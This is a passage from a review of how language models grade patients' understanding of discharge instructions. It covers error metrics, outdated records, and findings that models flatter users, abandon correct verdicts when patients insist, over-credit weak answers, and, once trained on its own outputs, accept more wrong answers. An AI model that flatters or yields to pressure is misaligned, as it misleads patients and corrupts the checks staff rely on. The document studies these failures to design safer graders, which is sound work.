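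The losartan answer is harder to judge. The instructions stopped losartan, which relaxes the blood vessels, and changed the dose of Lasix, which removes excess fluid. Cai and colleagues accept the verdict but say that a physician would have explained the difference between the two medicines. They do not mention the more worrying possibility that the volunteer thought Lasix had replaced losartan. The word "changed" in the instructions suggests that the patient was already taking Lasix, so someone who thought it was new might take the new tablets as well as the old ones. The volunteer may also have understood everything and typed in a hurry. Asking what had changed with the Lasix would probably show which explanation is right.

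In the blood pressure case, the rule gives the same grade as Cai and colleagues, who call the answer completely correct. The instructions say that staff gave medicines "to lower your blood pressure", but not that it fell. PaniniQA's question templates distinguish a treatment's goal from its result, so the system may have counted only the better breathing as the result. Even if so, the answer contains the required element, and nothing in the instructions contradicts the rest.

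The stroke instructions listed seven signs: headache, weakness, numbness, slurred speech, confusion, dizziness and trouble walking. The simulated patient remembered two. Zhang and colleagues don't show a grade for this answer, but they object that the question demands too much of a patient's memory. They suggest giving some of the signs and asking for the others, but that still tests recall of a list. A better question might describe a situation, such as waking up with a numb arm, and ask what the patient would do. The required element would then be the action in the instructions, to call the doctor or go to the emergency room.

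### Questions that the source document cannot settle

In the allergy case, the discharge instructions mentioned an aspirin allergy and the simulated patient said "I'm allergic to peanuts". The tutor replied that this was incorrect and that the patient was allergic to aspirin, not peanuts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the instructions do not rule out other allergies. The patient had left out aspirin but had not contradicted the instructions. The feedback could be dangerous to a real patient who believed it, and if the peanut allergy was missing from the hospital's records, the system would also have discarded information that staff needed.

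Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of question to the plain GPT-4 tutor they used for comparison. EHRTutor's question filter might not catch this one, because the instructions do contain an answer, though it may be incomplete. It would be safer to ask which medicine allergy the instructions mention. Anything else the patient reports can go to staff ungraded.

Other questions, like the one about the airway stent, can't be answered from the document. Another set of PaniniQA instructions mentioned "close follow-up" with a primary care physician and an allergist, and GPT-3.5 asked when the appointment was. The grader could not confirm the right date even if the patient read it from an appointment card.

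Gaps like this are common. *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2024) lists five things that instructions should cover: the diagnosis, how long the illness should last, care at home, reasons to return, and follow-up. Many patients do not get all five. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (2020) reports that emergency departments often give incomplete information, especially about when to return. The stroke list above also leaves out a drooping face, one of the best-known signs.

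*Patients' ability to read and understand dosing instructions of their own medicines* (2018) handles missing instructions differently, scoring patients against the number of instructions the pharmacist should have written for that type of medicine. This can reveal an incomplete label, but it can also lower a patient's score because of the pharmacist's omission. The system should therefore report missing instructions to the pharmacy and leave them out of the patient's verdict.

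### Documents that are wrong or out of date

A patient's answer that contradicts the document may still be true, because the document can be wrong. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients who could read their doctors' notes online. About one in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40 percent of these patients thought it was serious. The most serious mistakes included wrong diagnoses, wrong medicines and notes about a different patient. Only 22 percent of the people invited responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to do so.

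Other surveys give different rates. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* (2021) found that 26 of 210 patients reported errors, but notes that some of these may be disagreements with the doctor. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* (2023), a Swedish survey, half of the mental health patients reported an error and about a third reported an omission. None of these figures is a rate for discharge instructions, but they show that a grader will sometimes meet a patient who knows better than the document. One patient in *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* (2023) reported rectal bleeding that was recorded as absent. A grader working from that record would have marked a truthful answer "incorrect".

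The HCTZ instruction may be another example. Physicians had reviewed these synthetic instructions, but patients usually take HCTZ once a day for high blood pressure, so "three times a day" needs the same check as the Toprol XL dose.

A document that was correct when the doctor wrote it can also be wrong a week later. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether models notice that a newer document has replaced an older one. The test used 48 cases in which one internet technical standard replaced another, not medical records. Four models checked answers that cited the old document, and were given the titles, dates and summaries of both versions. When they were also given an accurate record of replacements, they caught nearly every outdated citation.

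The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of the 24 from the texts alone, but caught one with this record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also led to false alarms about documents that were still valid.

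The numbers may differ for medication lists, but the result is a good reason not to give a grader old instructions marked "current" and rely on it to detect the error. An ordinary program can compare the date of the instructions with the date of the latest prescription, and withhold the verdict if the prescription is newer. Patients may also know about changes that the hospital doesn't. If a patient writes "my own doctor cut it to one a day", the system should record the contradiction and the explanation, and not tell the patient to go back to two.

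### Whether every missing element counts the same

Under the rule above, a patient who forgets a warning sign and a patient who forgets that a tablet should be taken with food both get "partially correct". Treating these omissions equally makes the rule easy to apply, makes two graders more likely to agree, and means nobody has to defend a set of weights. Weights can also have little to do with how dangerous a mistake is. Krause and colleagues gave dosage twice as many points as frequency because they expected more nuanced answers about dosage, not because mistakes about it do more harm.

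The same study provides a strong argument against equal treatment. Krause and colleagues also asked about sick day rules, which tell patients to pause or adjust certain medicines while they are ill, for example to stop a diuretic when they are vomiting. These rules applied to 271 of the patients' medicines, and patients knew the rule for three of them. The researchers left this result out of the main score, which had a median of 5 out of 6. Doctors may never have told the patients about the rules, so the patients are not necessarily at fault. But if the main score had been used as a discharge check, many patients would have done well without knowing when their medicines could harm them.

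A missing warning sign should usually count for more than a missing detail, but giving warning signs extra points is a poor way to achieve this because a patient can still make up for a dangerous gap by remembering several trivial facts. A better way is for a clinician to mark the critical elements in advance. If an answer omits one, the system asks the patient about it directly, however good the rest of the answer is.

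Only some warning signs need to be marked critical. A patient who forgets dizziness but would go to hospital with any sudden, strange symptom is probably safe, but a patient on a blood thinner who doesn't know that black stools can mean internal bleeding may not think to call anyone. An omission can also be more dangerous than a contradiction. A patient who leaves out black stools is in more danger than one who contradicts the instructions by giving the wrong day for a routine appointment. The critical mark therefore has to be separate from the verdict.

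## How grading errors are counted

Once the labels have fixed meanings, a hospital can count how often a grader applies them wrongly by testing it on patients' answers that qualified people have already labelled. The usual summary is accuracy, the share of answers on which the grader and the people agree. Accuracy is easy to understand but a poor guide to safety, because a false pass and a false rejection lower it by the same amount.

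### A test with 1,000 answers

Suppose patients give 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. For simplicity, a grade of "partially correct" counts as a rejection. The grader rejects 80 percent of the wrong answers and accepts 90 percent of the right ones. It therefore rejects 160 wrong answers and accepts 40, and it accepts 720 right answers and rejects 80. Its accuracy is 880 out of 1,000, or 88 percent.

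Even a program that marked every answer "correct" without reading it would score 80 percent. The table compares that program and the grader described above with a lenient grader that accepts every right answer but catches only 80 of the wrong ones.

| | Grader in the example | Lenient grader | Program that passes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| False passes | 40 | 120 | 200 |
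| False rejections | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 5% | 13% | 20% |
| Kappa (explained below) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0 |

The lenient grader has the same accuracy as the grader in the example and makes three times as many false passes.

A nurse who sees "correct" in the record mainly needs to know what share of passes are wrong. Here 40 of the 760 passes are wrong, or about 5 percent, but this share depends on the patients as well as the grader. If half of the answers were wrong, perhaps because the instruction was badly written, the same grader would pass 100 wrong answers and 450 right ones, and 18 percent of its passes would be wrong. So a low share measured on easy questions doesn't apply to hard ones. The 80 and 90 percent rates are more stable, though they can also change if patients' mistakes become more subtle.

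In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend averaging these two rates to get balanced accuracy. They describe two automated judges that checked 1,000 items for rule violations, of which 83 were violations. The first judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. The first had lower accuracy than the second (85 percent against 90) but higher balanced accuracy (81 percent against 75). In the patient example, balanced accuracy would be 85 percent for the grader and 50 percent for the program that passes everyone.

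Balanced accuracy is a better single number, but a hospital should still look at both rates. Collot and colleagues rightly object that two numbers may not produce a clear winner, but whether to accept more false passes in exchange for fewer false rejections is a clinical decision, and averaging the rates fixes that trade-off without a clinician's input. The term "sensitivity" can also cause confusion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of right answers that the judge accepts, but a doctor who thinks of the check as a test for misunderstandings would use it to mean the share of wrong answers that the check catches.

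Grading errors also distort the totals. The grader in the example passes 76 percent of answers, although 80 percent are right. If the hospital rewrote an unclear instruction and the true share of right answers rose to 90 percent, the pass rate would rise only to 83 percent, an improvement of 7 points instead of 10. Collot and colleagues show that a grader with fixed error rates multiplies every such difference by the same factor, which is the share of right answers it passes plus the share of wrong answers it fails, minus one (here 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7). A hospital that knows both shares can therefore correct the measured difference.

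### Kappa

Kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if the grader gave the same number of each verdict at random. In the example, the grader marks 76 percent of answers "correct" and 80 percent really are right, so by chance 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8 percent of all answers would be right and marked right, and 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8 percent would be wrong and marked wrong. Chance agreement is therefore 65.6 percent, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. For the program that passes everyone, chance agreement is 80 percent, the same as its accuracy, so kappa is 0.

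With three ordered labels, some disagreements are worse than others. Weighted kappa allows for this by giving each disagreement a weight:

> weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ rᵢ cⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of answers that the person labeled i and the grader labeled j. Of all answers, rᵢ is the share the person labeled i, and cⱼ is the share the grader labeled j. The weight wᵢⱼ is 0 when the labels match and 1 when one is "correct" and the other "incorrect". For labels one step apart, it is ½ under linear weights and ¼ under quadratic weights. The top sum is the observed disagreement, and the bottom sum is the disagreement expected by chance.

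The value of a weighted kappa depends on the choice of weights. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, give the example of two experts who classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during labour as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 23 recordings and were one category apart on the other ten. Kappa calculated from these data is 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the weights.

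The next table shows what each combination of labels means for a patient, with the linear weight in brackets.

| Qualified person's label | Grader: correct | Grader: partially correct | Grader: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agreement (0) | False rejection (½) | False rejection (1) |
| Partially correct | False pass, if the gap is serious (½) | Agreement (0) | Too harsh (½) |
| Incorrect | False pass (1) | Too lenient (½) | Agreement (0) |

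Weighted kappa cannot show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict, because the weights are the same on both sides of the diagonal. Ordinary kappa has the same limitation. A grader that made 80 false passes and 40 false rejections on a set with 240 wrong answers would also get 0.65. If a patient leaves out how often to take a blood thinner and the grader passes the answer, weighted kappa gives that dangerous error only half the maximum weight, or a quarter under quadratic weights.

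Researchers should therefore publish the whole table of nine counts. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* does this for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 1,200 chatbot responses about radiology. The model agreed with a panel of specialists on 90.5 percent of them. It gave the top score to only two inaccurate responses, and it marked as ambiguous 102 responses that the panel accepted. The two misses should be measured as a share of the inaccurate responses, which would be 20 percent if only ten responses were inaccurate. The paper instead divides them by all 1,200 responses and calls the result, 0.17 percent, negligible.

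The error count also depends on which answers the researchers leave out. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models judge which of two chatbot answers was better, or whether they tied. On one set of comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85 percent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, can't explain all of it, because with three equally common labels, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure excludes the comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest. Dropping the "partially correct" answers could make a patient-answer grader look more accurate in the same way.

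### When almost every answer is right

Kappa also falls when one label is much more common than the others. The grader in the example has a kappa of 0.65 when a fifth of the answers are wrong. With the same two rates, kappa would be 0.70 if half the answers were wrong and 0.39 if one in twenty were.

*Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme gap between percent agreement and kappa. Two vascular surgeons scored 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions from 0 to 2 for how well they followed medical guidelines. The surgeons gave the same score 98.2 percent of the time, but their weighted kappa was 0.491, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 1.

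These figures are consistent with each surgeon marking down two answers, with only one answer marked down by both. They would then have disagreed on two of the 110 answers. Kappa would have been 1 if both had marked down the same two answers, and slightly below 0 if they had marked down entirely different ones. The interval is so wide because the result depends on a handful of answers.

The kappa of 0.491 reflects a real limitation. The surgeons saw almost no faulty answers, so their 98.2 percent agreement is weak evidence that they could recognize one. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, suggest considering weighted kappa when the categories are unbalanced, but Zhong's kappa was already weighted. It would be more useful to also report agreement separately for good and bad cases, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues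 (2026) do in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. In their example, two examiners decided whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding and agreed on 88 percent of left eyes, with a kappa of 0.18. Their agreement was 94 percent for "yes" but only 22 percent for "no".

### From one reply to a whole session

A small error rate per reply adds up over a session. In PaniniQA's audit, 86.4 percent of replies were correct, and the sessions with generated questions had about six questions each. If errors were independent, about 58 percent of those sessions (1 − 0.864⁶) would contain at least one incorrect reply.

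Errors are probably not independent. A confusing set of instructions could cause several errors in one session and none in the next, in which case the true share of sessions with an error would be below 58 percent. The audit found about 26 errors in 30 sessions, so the share could be at most about 87 percent, if no session had more than one.

The same calculation works for false passes alone. The grader in the example gives a false pass on 4 percent of all answers, so over six independent questions, about 22 percent of patients would have at least one wrong answer marked "correct".

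The 86.4 percent is uncertain because it comes from only 192 replies. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of a share p measured on n items (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). For this audit that is about 5 points, so the range is roughly 82 to 91 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items.

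The formula also assumes that each reply is separate evidence. But replies in one conversation share a patient and instructions, and the model sees its earlier replies when it writes each new one, so it may repeat a misreading. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses a standard correction that multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical results.

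The audit had 6.4 replies per conversation. If ρ were 0.2, the 192 replies would carry only as much information as about 92 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 5 points to 7. The 0.2 is a guess, and real values vary widely. Qiu found about 0.74 for variants of the same maths problem and 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had three answers per conversation, and allowing for the grouping widened most of the margins for one of its main measures.

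The margin of error is wider for false passes than for accuracy, because only patients' wrong answers count towards the false-pass rate. In the 1,000-answer example, accuracy has a margin of 2 points, but the 80 percent catch rate is calculated from the 200 wrong answers and has a margin of 5 to 6 points.

### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same answer, and valid if its verdicts are right. A program that marks every answer "correct" is perfectly reliable but not valid.

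Norman and colleagues found that real models can be consistent and still biased. They showed each model the same pairs of answers several times, in both orders. The verdicts of one small model, Qwen 3 8B, were almost perfectly repeatable (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet it favoured one position, first or second, about 69 percent of the time, when an unbiased judge would have been close to 50. A grader that reads one patient's answer at a time can't have this particular bias, but it could just as consistently accept an answer that gives a dose without a frequency. Running the grader twice would not reveal that error, so its verdicts have to be compared with the correct ones.

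### The human standard

The right verdicts have to come from people, and one person is not enough. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians each sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. Their weighted kappa against an agreed standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Had the lowest-scoring clinician been the standard, a model that matched the agreed answers perfectly would have scored only 0.15. The 5-point margin on PaniniQA's audit does not account for mistakes by its only rater.

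A better method is to have at least two qualified people label each answer separately, without seeing the grader's verdict, and then settle their disagreements. The surgeons in Zhong's study first practised on borderline examples that were not part of the test. They then scored the real answers independently, and a senior surgeon decided the final scores. Agreement must be calculated from the original scores, as Zhong and colleagues did, because the final scores no longer contain any disagreement.

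The original labels also show how well a person does at the same task. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* reports such a comparison for chatbot answers to questions about eyes. For ratings of accuracy, a model's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.79, higher than the 0.66 between the ophthalmologist and a trainee. For ratings of completeness, the model's kappa was 0.44, lower than the 0.57 between the two doctors.

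If patients' answers are similar, "partially correct" will be the hardest label to apply, because it depends on judging what is missing. Some disagreement between raters may come from an unclear question, so the hospital should decide what the question requires before it counts the grader's verdict as right or wrong.

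## When the grader accepts a wrong answer

Several things can cause a grader to pass a wrong answer, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Researchers have measured most of these causes in tutoring, exam marking and general question answering, or in medical conversations where the model gave advice. Their figures show how models err on these related tasks, but don't measure how often a grader would pass a patient's wrong answer.

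### Agreeing with the patient

Preference training can make chat-tuned models sycophantic. In this training, a second model learns to predict which of two replies people will choose, and the chat model then learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes choose agreement over accuracy, the second model's scores will sometimes favor agreement too.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on statistics exams, cites research by Sharma and colleagues to support this explanation. In the exam study, the model kept praising students who answered incorrectly. One reply began with "Good work" and then said that the answer had not covered every part of the question. Misplaced praise does little harm if it affects only the feedback, but in PaniniQA the same reply also has to contain the verdict.

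A patient's answer can influence the grader just by being in the prompt. Suppose the instructions say to take a tablet at night and the patient types, "In the morning, right?" *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested the effect of guesses like this outside health, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions and five OpenAI models. The accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by about as much when the student mentioned the right one. The larger models were less affected, but GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had mentioned on 6.2 percent of questions, compared with 4.4 percent for the older GPT-4o.

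In medicine, a verified answer in the prompt makes this kind of agreement much rarer. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) put false claims into users' questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models agreed with the claim in 3.7 percent of trials without the verified answer and 1.3 percent with it. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that agreed least often, did so in 0.02 percent of trials with the verified answer. It also judged all the replies, which may have biased the results in its favour, although its judgements agreed well with those of human raters on a sample. This is probably the closest test to a grader that checks a patient's first answer against a reference answer, and the result is reassuring.

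### When the patient insists

A patient who has just been told that "one a day" is wrong may reply, "No, it's definitely one a day." If the model grades answers within the conversation, it may then accept the wrong answer. Five experiments tested similar situations, but none had a model grade a patient's answer.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, some of them medical, and then contradicted the answers. Ping and colleagues did the same with open medical questions. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote conversations in which a patient argues over five messages for an unsafe belief, for example about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insists three times on a wrong diagnosis without mentioning any new symptoms.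 Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, had simulated students defend misconceptions in school subjects, for instance by saying that their notes proved them right.

| Study | What the user does | How often the models gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Khashabi | Says "The answer should be" and a wrong option | 76% of right answers abandoned |
| Ping and colleagues | Challenges a right medical answer once | 7% |
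| Joy and Farhan | Argues for an unsafe belief | 6% of replies to the first message, 76% to the fifth |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Insists on a wrong but similar diagnosis | 32% on average |
| Kasneci and Kasneci | Defends a misconception | 14% |

The rates vary so much because the studies tested models in different ways. Kim and Khashabi tested models from 2024 and 2025 on questions that models had disagreed about, so many of the questions were hard. Joy and Farhan counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief at all, even if it also gave sensible warnings. GPT-OSS-120B gave in to a single challenge from Ping and colleagues less than 1 percent of the time, but 35 percent of its replies to Joy and Farhan's persistent patients were unsafe. A patient who keeps arguing may therefore be much more likely to sway the grader than one who objects once.

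The most relevant results for current models come from Manoranjan and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free versions of the two most popular chat assistants. Claude never accepted a disease that the researchers had invented, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8 percent of conversations. When the patient proposed a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, Claude accepted it in 10.7 percent of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 percent. Wrong answers in a comprehension check are often close to right too, such as the right tablet at the wrong time. But diagnosis is harder than checking an answer against written instructions, and a model that is uncertain has more reason to change its answer.

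Some of the measured sycophancy may be grading error, because models usually do the grading. *FIGS* (2026) repeated an older test and had two models grade the same 2,000 answers. Most of the cases that GPT-4o flagged turned out to be its own grading errors. In one, the assistant had corrected a wrong answer after the user challenged it. Models can also miss sycophancy. When Kasneci and Kasneci used GPT-5.2 as a judge, it flagged none of the 322 replies in which GPT-5.2, as the tutor, had given in. It also missed 200 of the 210 replies in which Claude had given in, so a bias toward its own replies can't be the only explanation.

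Telling the model not to give in helps only somewhat. In Joy and Farhan's test, such an instruction lowered the share of unsafe replies from 58 to 44 percent. A verified answer in the prompt also helps less once the user pushes back. Ping and colleagues measured 6.3 percent with it and 7.8 percent without. For small models, facts in the prompt may hardly help. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) gave a small medical model the patient's record and then pressed it to change its answers. It yielded in 570 of 600 conversations. When they adjusted the model's internal activity at signs of pressure, it held out longer in 551. This requires access to the model's internals, which hospitals using a commercial service don't have.

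A better approach is to keep the argument away from the grader. Kim and Khashabi showed models a wrong answer with its full reasoning in two ways. When it came as a user's reply, the models abandoned their right answers 45 percent of the time on average. When the models judged their right answer and the wrong one side by side, the average was about 31 percent. That is still high, but these models had no source document to work from, and a comprehension check does provide one.

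The system can therefore save the first verdict and grade the patient's next answer in a new request, which contains only the question, the required elements and the new answer. The answer "It's definitely one a day" then contradicts the required "twice a day" as clearly as before. The feedback prompt, which already includes the verdict, should also include an instruction not to change it.

A patient who objects to a verdict may also be right. In Kim and Khashabi's test, the blunt objection "The answer should be" made models drop 93 percent of their wrong answers as well as 76 percent of their right ones. If a patient keeps objecting, the system should stop arguing, keep both the verdict and the objection, and pass them to a member of staff.

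### Grading without a reference answer

Suppose a patient says they will keep a dressing dry for two days, but the surgeon wants five. Two days sounds reasonable, and a grader given only the question and the answer has no basis for marking it wrong.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested this in three languages, though not in health. Without a reference answer, the models they used as judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements. The 85 percent is the most extreme result, but it shows that some of the original verdicts were unreliable.

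Giving a grader a source document provides most of the accuracy gain that a reference answer would. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge had a balanced accuracy of 65 percent with nothing to check answers against, 85 percent with the relevant knowledge, and 92 percent with a reference answer instead. According to the paper, part of the gain from 85 to 92 percent is mechanical, because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference. Patients use their own words, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain.

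A current model can be strict when it has a reference answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged answers to general knowledge questions and passed only about 3 percent of the wrong ones. It also rejected about 20 percent of the right ones, partly because the reference answers were incomplete.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) helps explain why a missing reference does so much harm. Zhou had small open-weight models judge answers to school maths problems, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, initially accepted 65 percent of its own wrong answers. Zhou then trained it to write answers that it would accept as a judge. Its answers became no more accurate, but it now accepted 91 percent of the wrong ones. A judge that starts from someone else's answer tends to check whether it looks plausible, so it can accept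 a wrong answer that does.

Asking the judge to work the problem out again did not fix this, and it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to an answer of its own before using the one it was grading, the figure fell to 1.2 percent. The reason is simple. If a judge settles on its own answer independently and passes only answers that match it, it can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. So its false passes have an upper limit:

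> share of wrong answers passed ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those questions

In Zhou's test, this limit was about 7 percent. A hospital can do the same by having the model write the expected answer from the discharge instructions before it sees what the patient typed. DischargeBench already does this when it extracts its reference answers. The improvement may be smaller for patients' answers, because Zhou used maths problems, which have a single answer that is easy to match, and had trained a model to produce convincing mistakes.

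A second grader is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Zhou also tried a panel of three models from different developers that passed an answer only if all three accepted it. The panel still passed 44 percent of the wrong answers before the training and 55 percent after it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar problem with newer models. Of 84 verdicts that a specialised grading model had confidently got wrong, the middle verdict of three general models repeated the mistake in 73. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, which would make correct verdicts look like shared mistakes. Still, agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a reference answer.

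A reference answer does not help if the grader disregards it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures in which a grader's own knowledge interferes with its use of the reference. With the Toprol XL instruction, for example, the grader could accept the usual "once a day" even though the reference answer says twice. A hospital can test for this by including a few unusual but correct prescriptions among its test questions.

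### Generosity towards weak answers

Some graders give poor answers high marks even when they have a marking guide. For example, a patient told to keep a wound dry, change the dressing daily and avoid baths might write only "I'll keep it clean," and a generous grader could accept that as the general idea.

*Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions* (Yoshioka, Honson and colleagues, 2025) compared three OpenAI models with an experienced human marker. All four used the same marking guide to score eight answers to a question about choosing spectacles.

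| Marker | Median mark | Lowest mark | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.5 | 45 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 77.5 | 70 | 90 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| o1 (2025) | 75 | 60 | 100 |

The models roughly agreed with the human grader on good answers, but disagreed more as the answers got worse. This is a problem for a comprehension check, which needs to catch weak answers. Yoshioka and colleagues suggest that the models may be less likely to give low marks because developers train them to avoid harming people.

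GPT-3.5 gave every answer between 70 and 90, which may explain why it seemed generous on the worst answers. A grader that gives every answer a similar mark will seem most generous on the worst ones, whether or not it tends to be lenient overall. This explanation fits o1 less well, because its marks were as spread out as the human grader's, but its lowest and highest marks were both 15 points higher.

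The study is too small to settle the question. GPT-3.5 wrote all eight answers, and the only human marker may have been strict. The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-3.5, but with eight answers even a large difference can fail to reach significance. The results for GPT-4 and o1 therefore do not show that they mark like a person.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar tendency in a much larger test outside health. Twelve models rated answers to 5,000 prompts without a reference, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most answers looking strong when a model reads them one at a time.

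Asking the grader for the status of each required element should help, because it then has to find "change the dressing daily" in the patient's words instead of passing the answer on a general impression. None of these studies measured how much this helps, or whether the newest models still accept too many wrong answers. A hospital can find out by including many weak answers in its test set and reporting their results separately.

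### Echoed words, vague answers and length

An answer can sound right but leave out the information the question asks for. Suppose the system asks a patient on Xarelto what they would do if they noticed signs of bleeding, and the patient writes, "Xarelto can cause bleeding, so I would take any signs of bleeding very seriously and respond appropriately." The answer is fluent, relevant and true, but it repeats the question and doesn't say that the patient would call the doctor.

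Models have rewarded this kind of writing in other tasks. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge how relevant a passage is to a web search. The models gave inflated scores, and their judgements could be highly sensitive to passage length and superficial word matches. A patient who copies words from the question could benefit from the same weakness.

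Explanations also make wrong answers more persuasive. Models gave up their right answers 45 percent of the time when Kim and Khashabi's challenge contained a full line of reasoning, 34 percent when half of the reasoning was cut, and 16 percent when the challenge gave only the wrong answer. So a patient who explains at length why they stopped a medicine may get a better verdict than one who just says that they stopped it. But a wrong answer doesn't have to be long to be accepted. After Zhou's training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before.

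A grading prompt can forbid credit for keywords alone. The prompt in *BenGER* (2026), a test based on German law exams, gives no points for keywords that the student does not define or apply to the case. An equivalent rule for patients would give no credit for naming a topic without saying what to do about it. The sample prompt earlier goes further by requiring the grader to copy the patient's words for each required element. In the Xarelto answer, the grader would find no words for "call the doctor" and would have to write "none".

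No one has measured how many false passes these rules prevent, but a hospital can easily test them. It can turn each question into an empty answer, such as "I would deal with the bleeding in the right way," and count how many the grader passes, which should be none. It can also submit short and long versions of the same wrong answer to check that length doesn't affect the verdict.

### One wrong element in a mostly right answer

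The most dangerous wrong answers may be those that are nearly right. A patient's instructions might say to take 5 mg of liquid morphine from a bottle that contains 10 mg per 5 mL. If the patient writes "5 mL every four hours, only when I need it", the medicine, the number and the timing may all match the instructions, but 5 mL contains 10 mg, which is double the dose. Similarly, "I can take ibuprofen with my blood thinner" differs from the correct answer only by a missing "not".

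A marking guide that only adds points cannot catch these mistakes. The guide that Yoshioka and colleagues used deducted nothing for incorrect statements, even grossly wrong ones, whether the human or a model was marking. A grader can also pass a half-wrong answer without using points, as the "correct" verdict on PaniniQA's guaifenesin answer shows.

Feng and colleagues added a separate check to their grader. After comparing an answer with the reference, the model checks whether the answer contains a false statement about what the question asked. If it does, a program cuts the main part of the score to a quarter, even if the answer matches the reference. The check is sensible, but they did not test it by itself, so its benefit is unproven. On average, their whole grader gave wrong answers 7 percent of full credit, compared with 3 percent for the simpler judge described above, probably because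 they had designed their grader mainly to give credit for right answers that the references had missed.

An ordinary program is a better safeguard for numbers and units. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that when a task has a single correct answer, using a program to compare the output with that answer was the most precise check it measured. In a pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact matching accepted none of 26 wrong answers but rejected 42 percent of the right ones. It would therefore be a poor grader on its own, but it could work well for flagging possible errors. If the patient's number or unit differs from the one in the instructions, the program can block the verdict "correct" and have the system ask how the patient will measure the dose.

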